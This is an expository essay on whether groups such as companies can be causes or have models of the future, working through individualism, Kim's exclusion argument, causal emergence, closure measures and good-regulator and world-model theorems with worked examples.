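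The critique also supports individualism less than economists sometimes suppose. The equation that still holds under the new policy in the invented economy includes average expected inflation, which is a group-level variable like the others. The economist erred by leaving it out, and could have included it without describing any individual worker. Regularities about individuals can fail in the same way. A worker who always asks for a 2% raise may stop doing so once prices rise by 6%. Many of the models that economists built in response also treat a firm as one decision-maker with expectations about the future. If a firm is only shorthand for its members, these models still don't explain events through individuals.

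### The cheque and the bank

An account of the members can also depend on institutions without naming them. Lukes arranges the things we can say about individuals from the least to the most social: their brain states, then their aggression or gratification, then their cooperation or power, and finally their cashing cheques, saluting or voting. The last group still describes individuals, but people can cash cheques only where there are banks.

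Lukes uses the list to set a dilemma for individualists. If they restrict themselves to the first three kinds of description, they have to throw out most of the explanations that historians and sociologists give. Lukes borrows an example in which a Martian watches a man mark a piece of paper that someone has passed to him through iron bars. The Martian understands once somebody tells him that a bank teller is certifying a withdrawal slip, and it is hard to see how facts about the teller's nervous system could have explained this to him. But if individualists allow the fourth kind, their descriptions already involve the institution. Lukes asks why we should have to talk about the bank teller but not the bank, and calls the requirement "futile linguistic purism".

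The economist Geoffrey Hodgson similarly argues in *Meanings of methodological individualism* (2007) that nobody has yet explained a social event in terms of individuals alone. Including the relations between people makes the individualist method workable, he argues, but it also brings in social structure.

Weber's followers can accept most of this. They never claimed that people's motives make sense apart from society, and cashing a cheque is clearly an action with an understandable reason. Lukes thinks this concession makes individualism pointless, but that seems too harsh, because individualism would still rule out the explanation that a reserve of unemployed workers exists because it serves the interests of capital, unless somebody could say whose actions maintain it. However, individualists can no longer claim that their explanations do without institutions.

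### Facts about groups and facts about people

Lukes attacks the third thesis. Many of its critics accept the second, ontological individualism, which holds that facts about individuals fix the social facts. The philosopher Brian Epstein thinks that ontological individualism is false as well. In *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* (2009), he argues that it can be true only in a form so weak that it is equivalent to physicalism, the view that physical facts fix all the facts.

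Suppose a fire one night destroys a company's only warehouse, along with uninsured stock worth more than the company's net assets. The company now owes more than it owns. No employee, creditor or customer has changed, and none will hear about the fire until morning. So the company's solvency depended on something besides the people, much as the spreadsheet company's forecast depended on whether a file was intact.

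An individualist could reply that the condition of the warehouse is part of the individuals' situation. Watkins did list physical resources and the environment among the parts of a social event. But if burnt stock counts as a fact about individuals, then soil, weather and computer files probably do too, and the thesis amounts to little more than the claim that nothing social is independent of the physical world. Individualists can accept this, though it means that much of an explanation can leave people out without becoming mysterious, because some of what determines a company's fate is not a fact about people.

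### Many arrangements, one result

The anthropologist and philosopher I. C. Jarvie claimed that "army" is merely the plural of "soldier", so that one could translate any statement about an army into statements about soldiers. The philosopher of social science Harold Kincaid argued in the 1980s that multiple realisability is an obstacle to such translations. The individualist would need to say, in terms of individuals, what all bureaucracies or all revolutions have in common. But indefinitely many arrangements of people can make up a bureaucracy, and these arrangements may have nothing in common except that they are all bureaucracies.

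Gehring and Marx give the example of the United Nations Security Council. A substantive resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If nobody abstains, 848 combinations of votes will pass it. One can describe a resolution by listing who voted for it, but the list doesn't fit the next resolution, which may pass with different votes and have the same legal force.

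Sober (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, disputes how much follows from cases like this. The list of votes explains why this resolution passed, and it is no worse an explanation because there are 847 other lists. People will prefer the group-level account if they want to know what all such resolutions have in common, or the list if they want detail, and Sober sees no objective reason to rank one interest above the other. Ross replies that his treatment misses important parts of multiple realisability. In her view, multiple realisability is connected with a common kind of causal complexity in biology that does create problems for lower-level explanations.

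Members' motives can also be irrelevant to explaining a social event. Violent crime fell sharply in the United States in the 1990s, and criminologists tested rival explanations by comparing statistics from different cities. New York and San Francisco policed their streets very differently but saw similar declines, which counts against the idea that police tactics caused them. The encyclopedia's entry on individualism includes a hypothetical case in which the real cause was a fall in the number of young men. Each crime might then have had its own motive, but listing the motives would not help explain the decline.

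### List and Spiekermann's reconciliation

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, offer each side part of what it wants. They accept that political events result from the attitudes and behaviour of individuals. But they think that some events need a group-level explanation, and they give three conditions that together settle when:

- Multiple levels: one can describe the system both by its members' properties and by properties of the whole.
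- Multiple realisability: so many different arrangements of members can produce the group-level property that it isn't feasible to redescribe it in terms of the members.
- Robustness: the group-level property has its effect whichever of these arrangements produces it.

Their example is the hypothesis that democracies do not go to war with one another. A common explanation is that democratic institutions favour compromise. Many different combinations of voters, parties and leaders can make a country democratic, and if the hypothesis is right, democracies stay at peace with one another whatever the combination. An account of only the individual politicians in two such countries would leave out that both are democracies, which is what explains the peace.

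Each condition can fail. A crowd at a bus stop may have no interesting properties beyond a list of who is there. In an absolute monarchy, "the state has decided on war" may mean only that the king has, so we can redescribe the decision in terms of one man. The third condition most often decides real disputes. If democracies had kept the peace only when they shared an enemy, we would have to mention the enemy to explain the peace. Suppose, similarly, that Security Council arms embargoes work when the target's main supplier votes for them and fail when that country abstains. "The Council imposed an embargo" would then be a poor explanation of why the weapons stopped arriving, and we would have to look at the votes.

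The Lucas critique describes a failure of this third condition. Inflation of 6% affects unemployment differently when people expected 2% than when they expected 6%. Individualists are right to insist on looking at the members here, because the group-level relation between inflation and unemployment depends on what the members expect, and a change of policy changes their expectations. This reason doesn't depend on any claim about what really exists or which events we can understand.

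The conditions do not specify which arrangements of people a social regularity must survive, and no regularity would survive every possible one. For a government, the relevant arrangements are presumably those that its own policy might bring about. The conditions may also favor explanations that are too abstract. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, makes this objection to a related theory, on which a cause is something we could change in order to change its effect. She argues that the theory puts too few limits on the choice of variables, so it either gives no preference to high-level explanations or recommends ones that are too high-level. List and Spiekermann face a similar difficulty, because "some condition that prevents war" has its effect in every arrangement but would be a useless explanation of peace. A more basic objection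 is the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's argument that the members' states already cause everything the group-level property is supposed to cause, which would leave that property with no effect of its own to be robust.

If we set Kim's argument aside, the company that follows its head of planning still doesn't meet the second condition. "The company expects demand to fall" means that whoever holds that post expects it to fall. The spreadsheet company does better. Countless combinations of orders from its forty branches can push the forecast below the line, and the rule lowers production in every case, even if the whole staff has changed since the board adopted it. This is a good reason to cite the company's forecast. But the fall in the number of young men may also meet all three conditions, and nobody thinks the young men of the United States are an agent.

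## Can a group-level state cause anything that its members do not already cause?

In the company with forty branches, the factory cut output after the forecast dropped below the board's threshold, so the low forecast seems to have caused the cut. But the forecast was low only because particular branches had sent in particular orders, and output fell only because particular employees shut down a production line. If those events were enough to reduce output, it is hard to see how the company's forecast contributed anything more.

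### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim developed this worry in the 1990s as an argument about minds. He aimed it at philosophers who think that mental states depend on brain states without being identical to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls it the leading objection to their view. If we use "lower-level state" for the company's orders, files and employees, the argument runs like this:

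1. The low forecast supervenes on the lower-level state.
2. The two are not identical, because different orders could have produced an equally low forecast.
3. The lower-level state was sufficient for the cut in output.
4. No event has two sufficient causes at the same time, except in cases like that of a victim whom two marksmen shoot at once, when either bullet would have killed him.
5. The forecast and the orders are not like the two bullets, since neither is independent of the other.
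6. Therefore the low forecast did not cause the cut.

The same problem arises if the forecast causes only another group-level state, such as the company's official decision to cut. That decision also supervenes on lower-level facts, such as an entry in a file and an instruction to a foreman. The forecast could cause the decision only by causing those facts, which already have sufficient causes at the lower level.

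Methodological individualists should hesitate to use this argument. The foreman's belief that he has to stop the line supervenes on the state of his brain, so if the argument shows that the forecast caused nothing, it seems to show that his belief caused nothing either. The argument would then give no reason to prefer members to groups.

Kim tried to limit what his argument ruled out by allowing that a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack. A ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its particles can. In the same way, a board on which six of nine directors have voted yes may have effects that no single vote has. But individualists already accept explanations that cite how people are arranged. Kim's argument still threatens the further claim that the company's expectation, a state that many different arrangements could produce, caused something.

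### Three replies

Frank Jackson and Pettit concede a good deal to Kim. Pettit illustrates their reply with a closed flask that cracks as the water in it boils. One molecule hits the glass hard enough to break it, but if it had missed, another would have done the same, because the water was boiling. Jackson and Pettit say the temperature "programs for" the crack, meaning it ensures that some molecule will cause it. A program explanation cites a higher-level state of this kind. The low forecast similarly ensured that somebody would shut down a production line, even if the usual foreman was ill that day.

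This explains why we learn something from hearing about the forecast that a list of the day's events would leave out. But it makes the forecast only relevant to the cut, not strictly a cause of it. And if strict causation belongs only to the lowest level, then the foreman's decision also merely programs for the movements of his muscles, and the same applies at each level down to physics.

Stephen Yablo denies that the two levels compete. He imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and that pecks at a scarlet triangle. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so it would be odd to say that the triangle's being scarlet caused the peck and its being red did not. Yablo thinks a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include what the effect required and leave out what made no difference. "Scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked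 at crimson, and "coloured" is too general. By the same standard, the exact orders from forty branches are too specific a cause of the cut, "the company had a forecast" is too general, and "the forecast was below the line" is about right.

The proportional cause isn't always the group-level state. If the factory manager ignores the forecast and watches only her largest branch, that branch's orders are the proportional cause. The comparison with colour is the weak point. Nothing can be scarlet without being red, but a different formula in the spreadsheet would have produced a high forecast from the same forty orders. The comparison works only if we count the formula as part of the lower-level state.

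List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, go further and argue that the lower-level cause can be the one that drops out. They treat a cause as something that makes a difference. A state makes a difference to an effect if two things are true:

- If the state were present, the effect would occur.
- If the state were absent, the effect would not occur.

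Suppose the forecast is the sum of the branches' orders, the board's line is 10,000 units, and this month's orders come to 9,000. If one branch had ordered 201 units instead of 200, that exact set of orders would have been absent, but the factory would still have cut output. So the exact set of orders fails the second test. The low forecast passes both tests, since the factory would not have cut output if the forecast had been above the line. The group-level state is therefore the cause and excludes the lower-level one. In the case of the manager who watches her largest branch, the lower-level state is the cause and excludes the group-level one, because the forecast could have been low without any cut. List and Menzies conclude that whether Kim's fourth step is true depends on the facts of each case.

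People who think a cause must produce its effect, by passing on a force or exercising a power, will not accept the second test. On their view, the foreman's hand stopped the machine, and it doesn't matter that another hand would otherwise have stopped it. According to *Nonreductive physicalism or emergent dualism*, which defends the basic thrust of Kim's argument, the argument depends on a view like this about causal powers, although Kim does not acknowledge it. So the dispute about groups is partly a dispute about what causes are, which can't be settled by studying companies.

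A lower-level state also passes both of List and Menzies's tests, namely that the forty branches together ordered fewer than 10,000 units. An individualist can say this is a fact about the people who placed the orders, while a defender of group agency can say it is the same thing as the company's low forecast. List and Menzies give a good argument that the most detailed description doesn't always identify the cause, but their argument doesn't show that the cause was a state of an agent.

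August Faller's *Are There Really Social Causes?* discusses a problem that is particularly pressing for social states. In an example he takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, someone puts coins in a vending machine and gets a can of soda. The machine responds to the coins' size and weight and would have accepted worthless copies, so their value seems to have caused nothing. In the same way, the factory would have followed a forged forecast. The board's rule made the file the company's official forecast, but that rule is not in the file. Faller solves the problem by placing the cause in a whole large enough to contain whatever gives the thing its status. For the forecast, that may be the company, including its rule. For money or solvency, it is more like the whole society, in which case we often credit companies with what a society does.

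### A test for virtual machines

These replies depend on judgements about how specific a cause should be. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reframe a related question so that it can have a numerical answer. They ask how much member-level detail would improve a prediction of the group's future.

An invented cooperative has three members, who draw lots each month to choose a chair. In states 1, 2 and 3 the cooperative is running, with member 1, 2 or 3 as chair respectively. From each of these states it moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. In state 4 the cooperative has dissolved, and it stays dissolved. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that a running cooperative never dissolves. At the group level there are only two states, "running" and "dissolved".

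Someone who knows that the cooperative is running can predict whether it will be running next month just as well as someone who also knows who is in the chair. The group level is therefore informationally closed. Rosas and colleagues define this condition with an equation, in which X is the member-level process and Z is the group-level process:

I(past of Z; next L steps of Z) = I(past of X; next L steps of Z), for every L

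Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The left side measures how well the group's own history predicts its future, and the right side measures how well the members' full history predicts it. The right side can never be smaller, because the members' full history determines the group's. The gap between the two sides measures how far the group is from being closed. If the cooperative is as likely to be running as dissolved, both sides equal 1 bit.

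Now suppose that member 1 is quarrelsome, and the cooperative has a 30% chance of dissolving after each month in which she is in the chair. An observer who knows only that the cooperative is running will put the monthly risk at 10%. An observer who also knows who is in the chair will put it at 30% when she is and zero when she isn't, and will predict better over time.

The second condition, causal closure, holds when two ways of sorting the past give the same result. One groups together all the group-level histories that imply the same thing about the group's future. This gives the smallest set of states that predicts the group's future as well as its whole past does, which Rosas and colleagues call an ε-machine. The other sorts the member-level histories by what they imply about the group's future. In the original cooperative, both produce two states, running and dissolved. So anyone who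 wants the cooperative to be running next year only has to make sure that it is running now, and gains nothing by choosing who chairs it. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together.

To test for computational closure, we also sort the members' histories by what they imply about the members' own future. A group level is computationally closed if we can get its ε-machine by merging states of the members' ε-machine. This follows from the other two conditions when the group's state depends only on the members' present state, but it can also hold without them. The cooperative is computationally closed, but trivially so. Because each draw is random, knowing who is in the chair now doesn't help predict who will be there next, so the members' ε-machine also has only two states and carries out the same computation as the group's.

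Rosas and colleagues propose that a system is running software if it has a causally closed level above its components. One could then test whether a company is a virtual machine by predicting its future from company-level records, adding data about the staff, and checking whether the prediction improves. One of their examples is a simulation of refugees moving between locations. Under certain conditions, the number of people in each camp next month depends only on the numbers this month, so one can simulate the numbers exactly without simulating the individuals.

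The company with forty branches would pass part of this test. Once we know that the forecast is below the line, further facts about the orders don't help us predict what the factory will do under the board's rule. But next month's forecast depends on new orders, and a branch manager who knows that her best customer is nearly bankrupt can predict those orders better than somebody who has only the totals. Real organisations probably come close to closure only for some variables over some periods.

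Rosas and colleagues point out limits to the test. Pure noise passes it. If two clerks toss a coin each morning to decide who makes the tea, the results form a closed level, because nothing at any level helps to predict them. Rosas and colleagues classify such a level as trivial because its ε-machine has only one state. Their theory also assumes that a system's statistics stay the same over time, which is doubtful for a growing firm, and estimating ε-machines for large systems is difficult. Finally, we can use the results to predict the effects of an intervention only if the member-level data leave nothing out. For example, the records might show that a running cooperative keeps running but omit a donor who has been paying the rent.

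The review *Emergence* (2025) finds it unclear how these closures relate to novelty, which some people consider the point of calling something emergent. Closure means that the group-level state is enough to predict its own future, which can be true even if the group level adds nothing beyond its members.

### Can the group level carry more information?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, claims that a higher level of a system can have more effective information than the level beneath it, and calls this causal emergence. To measure effective information, an experimenter would set the system to each of its states equally often and observe the next state. Effective information is the mutual information between the state she sets and the state that follows.

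At the member level, she sets the cooperative to each of its four states a quarter of the time. The four possible results are then equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Knowing which state she set removes only some of it, because in three cases out of four, any of three members may be in the chair next. That leaves ¾ × log₂3, or about 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. At the group level, she sets "running" and "dissolved" half the time each, and each is certain to continue. The effective information is 1 bit, which seems to favor the group level.

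Hoel compares this to sending a message down a noisy line. Someone who used all four states as signals would try to send 2 bits at each step and make many errors, while someone who used only "running" and "dissolved" would send 1 bit at each step without errors.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, replies that the whole effect is a matter of normalisation. The experimenter tries "dissolved" a quarter of the time at the member level but half the time at the group level. The fair comparison uses the same weights for both:

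| How often the experimenter sets each state | Member level | Group level |
|---|---|---|
| States 1, 2, 3 and 4: ¼ each | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| States 1, 2 and 3: ⅙ each; state 4: ½ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In each row, the member-level and group-level figures are equal. Hoel compares the member-level figure from the first row with the group-level figure from the second. Aaronson makes the point with a system of eight states and no randomness, where those two figures are 0.54 bits and 1 bit. He says that when the weights match, the lower level can never predict worse than the higher level, because anyone who knows the lower-level state can work out the higher-level one.

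Hoel acknowledged in 2016 that a change of scale "warps" the distribution of interventions, and suggested that the warped distribution might sometimes occur in nature. For example, a court might decide by coin toss whether the cooperative should exist, regardless of who chairs it. But that is the case in the second row of the table, where the members' states also carry 1 bit. In *A Primer on Causal Emergence*, Hoel treats Aaronson's criticism as a misunderstanding of the theory. The arithmetic supports Aaronson if the question is which level carries more information about the future.

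A description can also score higher on effective information because it leaves out something useful. In the version with the quarrelsome chair, Hoel's method gives the member level 0.69 bits and the group level 0.76, so the group level scores higher even though it is no longer closed. If both levels use the second row's weights, the member level scores higher, with 0.85 bits to the group's 0.76. Later researchers also require the higher-level states to predict the lower-level ones to a set accuracy. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) argues that a usable higher-level description needs small errors in both directions.

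### Hoel's revision

In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) tried to show that the gain was not specific to one measure. They examined more than a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) then rebuilt the theory on two properties these measures have in common, which are how reliably a state leads to its effect and how far different states lead to different effects. One version of the new score amounts to the mutual information divided by the maximum possible for the level's number of states, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two.

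The cooperative scores 0.41 at the member level and 1 at the group level. With the second row's weights for both levels, the scores are 0.5 and 1, so Hoel is right that the gain no longer depends on using mismatched weights. But the member level still carries the full bit of information about the future. It scores lower because it has twice as much capacity and half of it is wasted on the random choice of a chair, which doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether the cooperative will survive. Hoel thinks that reducing uncertainty in this way is exactly what a higher level contributes to causation. Aaronson could accept the arithmetic and deny that this contribution is anything beyond what the members do.

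Under the original theory, only the level with the most effective information counted. This could exclude the lower level altogether, which Hoel now regards as a defect. In the new version, several levels can contribute, and each gets credit for what it adds along a path from the most detailed description to the least. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend this to all of a system's levels and classify systems as "top-heavy" or "bottom-heavy" according to where most of the causal contribution lies.

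Hoel also argues that a level can be closed, and so a valid summary of the one below, yet contribute nothing. If the cooperative's members took the chair in a fixed order instead of drawing lots, the group level would still be closed. But each member-level state would lead with certainty to its own successor, so both levels would score 1 and the group level would contribute nothing. This is a strange result for anyone who wants to use the theory to identify real group-level causes. The cooperative survives in the same way under either arrangement, yet its being a running cooperative counts as a causal contribution only if its members draw lots.

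The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) lists several objections to the earlier theory, including that there is no empirical reason to prefer the uniform distribution to any other. It reports the philosopher Joe Dewhurst's argument that Hoel's emergence concerns our explanations and does not reveal new causal powers. Hoel's own examples fit this reading, because their higher levels are fully reducible to the lower ones. He says the gain in his measures is not reducible, but he traces it to uncertainty in the causal model. He grants that the gain disappears if the lowest level has no noise and no two states lead to the same result, but replies that few causal models in science are like that.

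Closure is the more useful result for the debate about groups. If a company's variables are closed, we can predict them without describing the staff, and with complete enough data we can also control them that way. The company's members can discover and use this closure, which holds even if Kim is right that all causation happens at a lower level. It requires no force beyond those of physics, since every closed level in these examples follows from the rules of the level below it.

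Having a closed level doesn't make the company an agent either. Rosas and colleagues show that the number of gas molecules in each half of a container forms a closed level, yet a gas has no goals. The cooperative likewise has no model of the future. An observer who knows it is in the state "running" can be certain that it will be running next month, but the cooperative doesn't use that state to choose anything.

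## What would show that a group, and not just its members, models the future?

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen called a system anticipatory if it contains a model of itself or its surroundings and changes now because of what that model predicts for later. A boiler controller that uses a weather forecast meets this definition if it starts the boiler at four o'clock because freezing is forecast for six. An ordinary thermostat doesn't, because it responds only to the present temperature.

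Some systems fall between correcting errors and predicting them. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe two ways in which a cow keeps its blood warm. A centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat after the blood has cooled. But if someone drives ice-cold air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby point out that error correction can never be perfect, since it starts only after an error has occurred. The skin reflex acts in time, but it may only link a single cue to a single response. Many company rules work the same way. A council contractor that sends out salt lorries whenever the temperature drops below 3°C acts before the roads freeze, without anyone there predicting anything.

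So a group that acts in good time may still have no model of the future. Four tests together would show that it has one of its own:

1. Some state of the group carries information about the future.
2. The group's actions follow that state.
3. Altering the state, and nothing else, would alter the actions.
4. The state is not a copy of one member's forecast.

Even a thermostat passes a loose reading of the first test, because a room that is cold now will probably still be cold in ten minutes. The state should therefore distinguish between situations that look the same now but will turn out differently. For example, a company might have the same stock in March and September, but a high forecast in one month and a low one in the other.

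The third test is needed because a forecast and an action can move together without one causing the other. Suppose a company writes a sales forecast to please its bank, while the factory manager looks only at the order books. The forecast and production both fall in a bad year, but rewriting the forecast would change nothing in the factory. Official government projections can also have no effect on what the government does. The fourth test rules out a company that simply follows its head of planning.

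### Three analysts and a file

Three analysts at a company each start out thinking that demand is as likely to fall next quarter as not. One studies freight bookings, another studies building permits, and the third telephones customers. Each finds evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if demand is going to fall as if it isn't. The evidence is independent, in the sense that once we know whether demand will fall, no analyst's findings tell us anything about the others'. Each analyst therefore puts the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%. They don't discuss it, but each enters the strength of the evidence in a shared file, which multiplies the entries:

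3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of 27/28, or about 96%, which nobody at the company believed beforehand. The factory has a standing instruction to cut output if the file shows more than 95%, so it cuts output.

This company passes all four tests. In quarters with evidence like this, demand falls about 96% of the time, whatever current sales look like. The factory bases its production on the file. If a clerk deletes one entry by mistake, the odds drop to 9 to 1, or 90%, and the factory carries on as before, although all three analysts' beliefs are unchanged. The forecast in the file is also not a copy of anyone's own forecast.

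Passing the fourth test should require more than producing a number that nobody holds. If two people expect 70% and 80% and their company splits the difference, its 75% is only a compromise between their forecasts. The figure of 96% is different because it combines evidence that each analyst had only part of. Averaging the three analysts' forecasts would have given 75% and discarded most of what they had found out. The order also matters, because if the analysts all come to believe 96% after reading the file, they are copying it.

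Pooling can also make a group's forecast worse. If all three analysts got their evidence from the same trade newsletter, there is only one piece of evidence and the right answer is 75%. The file will still show 96%, so the company will wrongly be more confident than anyone on its staff.

An individualist will correctly reply, as with the directors' votes, that the figure follows from what the members found and the rule for combining it. The multiplication adds no information, and a fourth analyst could have reached the same figure by asking the other three what they found.

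The remaining group-level claim is that the file, and no person's belief, determined what the factory did. Somebody who asked each analyst how likely a fall was would hear "75%" three times and wrongly predict that output would stay the same. The individualist avoids this mistake by including the file and its rule in the account. Suppose that all three analysts resign on Friday and the factory manager opens the file on Monday. At that point the evidence is in the file and in no current member's head, but the company still acts on it. The individualist can begin the explanation with what three former members once believed and wrote down, but must also include the file. This is enough to say that the company has a model of the future, but the example gives no reason to think that saying so explains anything the individualist's longer account leaves out.

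### Good regulators

Most groups don't record their expectations in one place, and success alone doesn't show that a group has a model of the future. A company that has kept its shelves properly stocked for thirty years doesn't necessarily contain anything that represents its customers.

The best-known argument of this kind is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lowest when the outcome is always the same. Suppose a bakery's customers ask for 10, 20 or 30 loaves a day, and the bakery wants five left at closing time for a soup kitchen. If it sometimes bakes 25 loaves and sometimes 30 when demand is 20, it has five left on some days and ten on others. It could make its results more uniform by always baking the amount that leads to whichever of those results is already more common overall. So if its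 results are as uniform as possible, they can't vary between days with the same demand. And if two actions lead to the same result for the same demand, the bakery can drop one without changing its results. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed response to each state of the system, which here means baking 15 loaves when demand is 10, 25 when it is 20, and 35 when it is 30. Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model of the system.

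This proves much less than the title of their paper suggests. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that the proof assumes the regulator can already see the system's state perfectly. The bakery would be baking after its customers had ordered, so it wouldn't need a forecast. Even a regulator that merely copied its input would count as having a model. Uniform results can also be bad. A bakery that bakes nothing, whatever the demand, gets uniform results because it has no loaves left on any night.

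Wentworth also describes conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Suppose a planning department reads the order books in January but doesn't learn until March whether it has to decide about hiring, borrowing or buying steel. It keeps as little information as it can while still being able to make the best possible decision in March. If every difference in its beliefs about demand would change the best choice in at least one of the possible decisions, it has to keep all the information that bears on demand. The smallest record that does this is equivalent to a probability for each possible level of demand.

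This is closer to what a defender of group agency needs, because the record would be about something the department hasn't yet seen. But to apply the result to a company, the defender would have to show that the company decides as well as possible, faces a wide enough range of decisions, and keeps no more information than it needs. Real companies decide imperfectly and keep more information than they need. The defender would also have to show that the information survives from January to March in the company's records and not in the memory of the woman who runs the department.

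In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a version of the theorem with hardly any assumptions. They show that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at regulation as having beliefs about its environment. For example, a thermostat might keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. The observer lists combinations of thermostat state and room state from which the temperature will never leave that range. If the list pairs "heating on" with certain room conditions, the observer says that a thermostat in the "heating on" state "believes" the room is in one of those conditions. Because the system never leaves the list, these beliefs always change consistently with the thermostat's readings.

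Even a doorstop has a model by this method. It has only one state, so it holds one unchanging belief, that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such a model trivial, in contrast to that of a detective, whose beliefs would change with each clue. But they also say that the observer has to choose where the system's boundary lies, what the system is trying to do and how it does it. The theorem therefore can't settle whether a model belongs to a group or to its members. An observer could draw the boundary around the head of planning, the planning department or the whole company, and each might qualify as having a model. Daisyworld, a simulated planet whose daisies keep its temperature steady, would also have beliefs under the theorem, although nothing on it makes a forecast.

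### Agents that can handle many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a more demanding result in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent succeeds at many different goals, anyone who can observe how it responds to different goals can work out how its environment behaves. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of the term for several quite different things, including video generators and learned simulators.

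Their method is to make the agent choose between two goals. Suppose we want to know how often a supplier delivers on time, and we can give a company any goal we like. We ask it to place a series of orders and achieve one of two results: at most r deliveries arrive on time, or more than r do. Its first move has to show which it has chosen. A competent company will choose "more than r" when r is very low and "at most r" when r is very high. If the supplier is on time 80% of the time, the company will switch when r is about 80% of the number of orders. We can therefore infer the supplier's reliability from the company's choices without looking inside the company.

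The proof requires the following:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can always get from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent can see which state the environment is in, has at least two actions, and doesn't choose at random.
- For goals made up of as many as n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

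If P is the true probability, the estimate of P is then off by no more than

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if P is 80%, n is 101 and δ is 10%, the error is at most about 6 percentage points. This maximum shrinks as the goals get longer. The agent has to meet the standard only for the small set of goals that the proof uses. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

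Agents that care only about the next step don't need such a model. A company that each morning picks the supplier most likely to deliver by evening needs to know which supplier that is, but not whether its chance is 60% or 90%. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly. A company can therefore respond very well to each day's events for years without any model of how one thing leads to another.

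*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything, provided that δ is less than one half. The extension assumes that goals refer to the true state of the world, so, oddly, an agent might achieve one without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Companies mostly pursue goals of this second kind, such as reported profit.

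To apply these theorems to a group, we would have to give it many different goals and watch what it did. A company's board won't pursue arbitrary goals just so researchers can measure what it knows about suppliers, though we might try this with a team in a laboratory. The probabilities would also have to stay fixed, but they often change when competitors and customers respond to what the company does, as workers responded to inflation policy in the case of the Phillips curve.

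A more basic limitation is that the method examines only the agent's behaviour, not its internal workings. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy, meaning its way of turning goals and past events into actions. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. So the theorem can help show whether a group's behaviour carries information about the future, but not which state inside the group is responsible, or whether that state is a copy of one person's forecast. A company that obeys a well-informed head of planning would do as well on this test as one with a pooled file.

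A researcher could partly get around this by offering the same choices to the group and to each member alone. Suppose someone offers the company with three analysts a bet that pays 1 if demand falls and costs 10 if it doesn't. A company that follows its file should take the bet, because the file gives odds of 27 to 1 that demand will fall. Each analyst, asked separately before reading the file, should refuse, because at odds of 3 to 1 it isn't worth risking more than 3 to win 1. If the company takes bets that every member would turn down, and wins them at the rate implied by the file, then it isn't copying any one member.

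### Active inference and the boundary of a group

Active inference is a theory of behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent has a generative model, which represents how hidden events in the world produce what the agent senses and how its actions would change those events. The agent acts to bring about the observations its model leads it to expect. For example, a hungry animal expects to be fed, so it looks for food. Because the model covers the results of possible actions, any agent that fits the theory models the future more or less by definition.

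*As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to groups, studying how the generative models of individual agents relate to an emergent generative model at the group level. The idea appeals to defenders of group agency because it offers a way to say what a group expects without simply listing its members' expectations. But a generative model fitted to a group's behaviour may only summarise what the group does, without describing any state that guides it. The third test would settle this. A researcher would have to find whatever in the group corresponds to the fitted expectation, change it, and see whether the group's behaviour changes as the model predicts.

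Much of the work on groups in this tradition concerns models that the members share. According to *A Variational Approach to Scripts*, the first demonstrations that agents of this kind could jointly produce a target pattern depended on every agent having the same generative model, with the same structure and parameters. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* describes how people in a group align their expectations through conversation and so get better at predicting one another. (Protention is Husserl's term for the sense of what is just about to happen.) These accounts may well explain how people coordinate. But if every member has the same model, any one of them can tell us what the group expects. The group therefore fails the fourth test, which the three analysts passed because they knew different things.

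To say that a group has a generative model, one also has to say where the group ends. Active inference theorists do this with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, knowing what is happening outside doesn't help us predict what is happening inside, and the reverse:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

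A cell's membrane is the usual example of a Markov blanket. A company's blanket might consist of the orders and news that come in and the goods and payments that go out.

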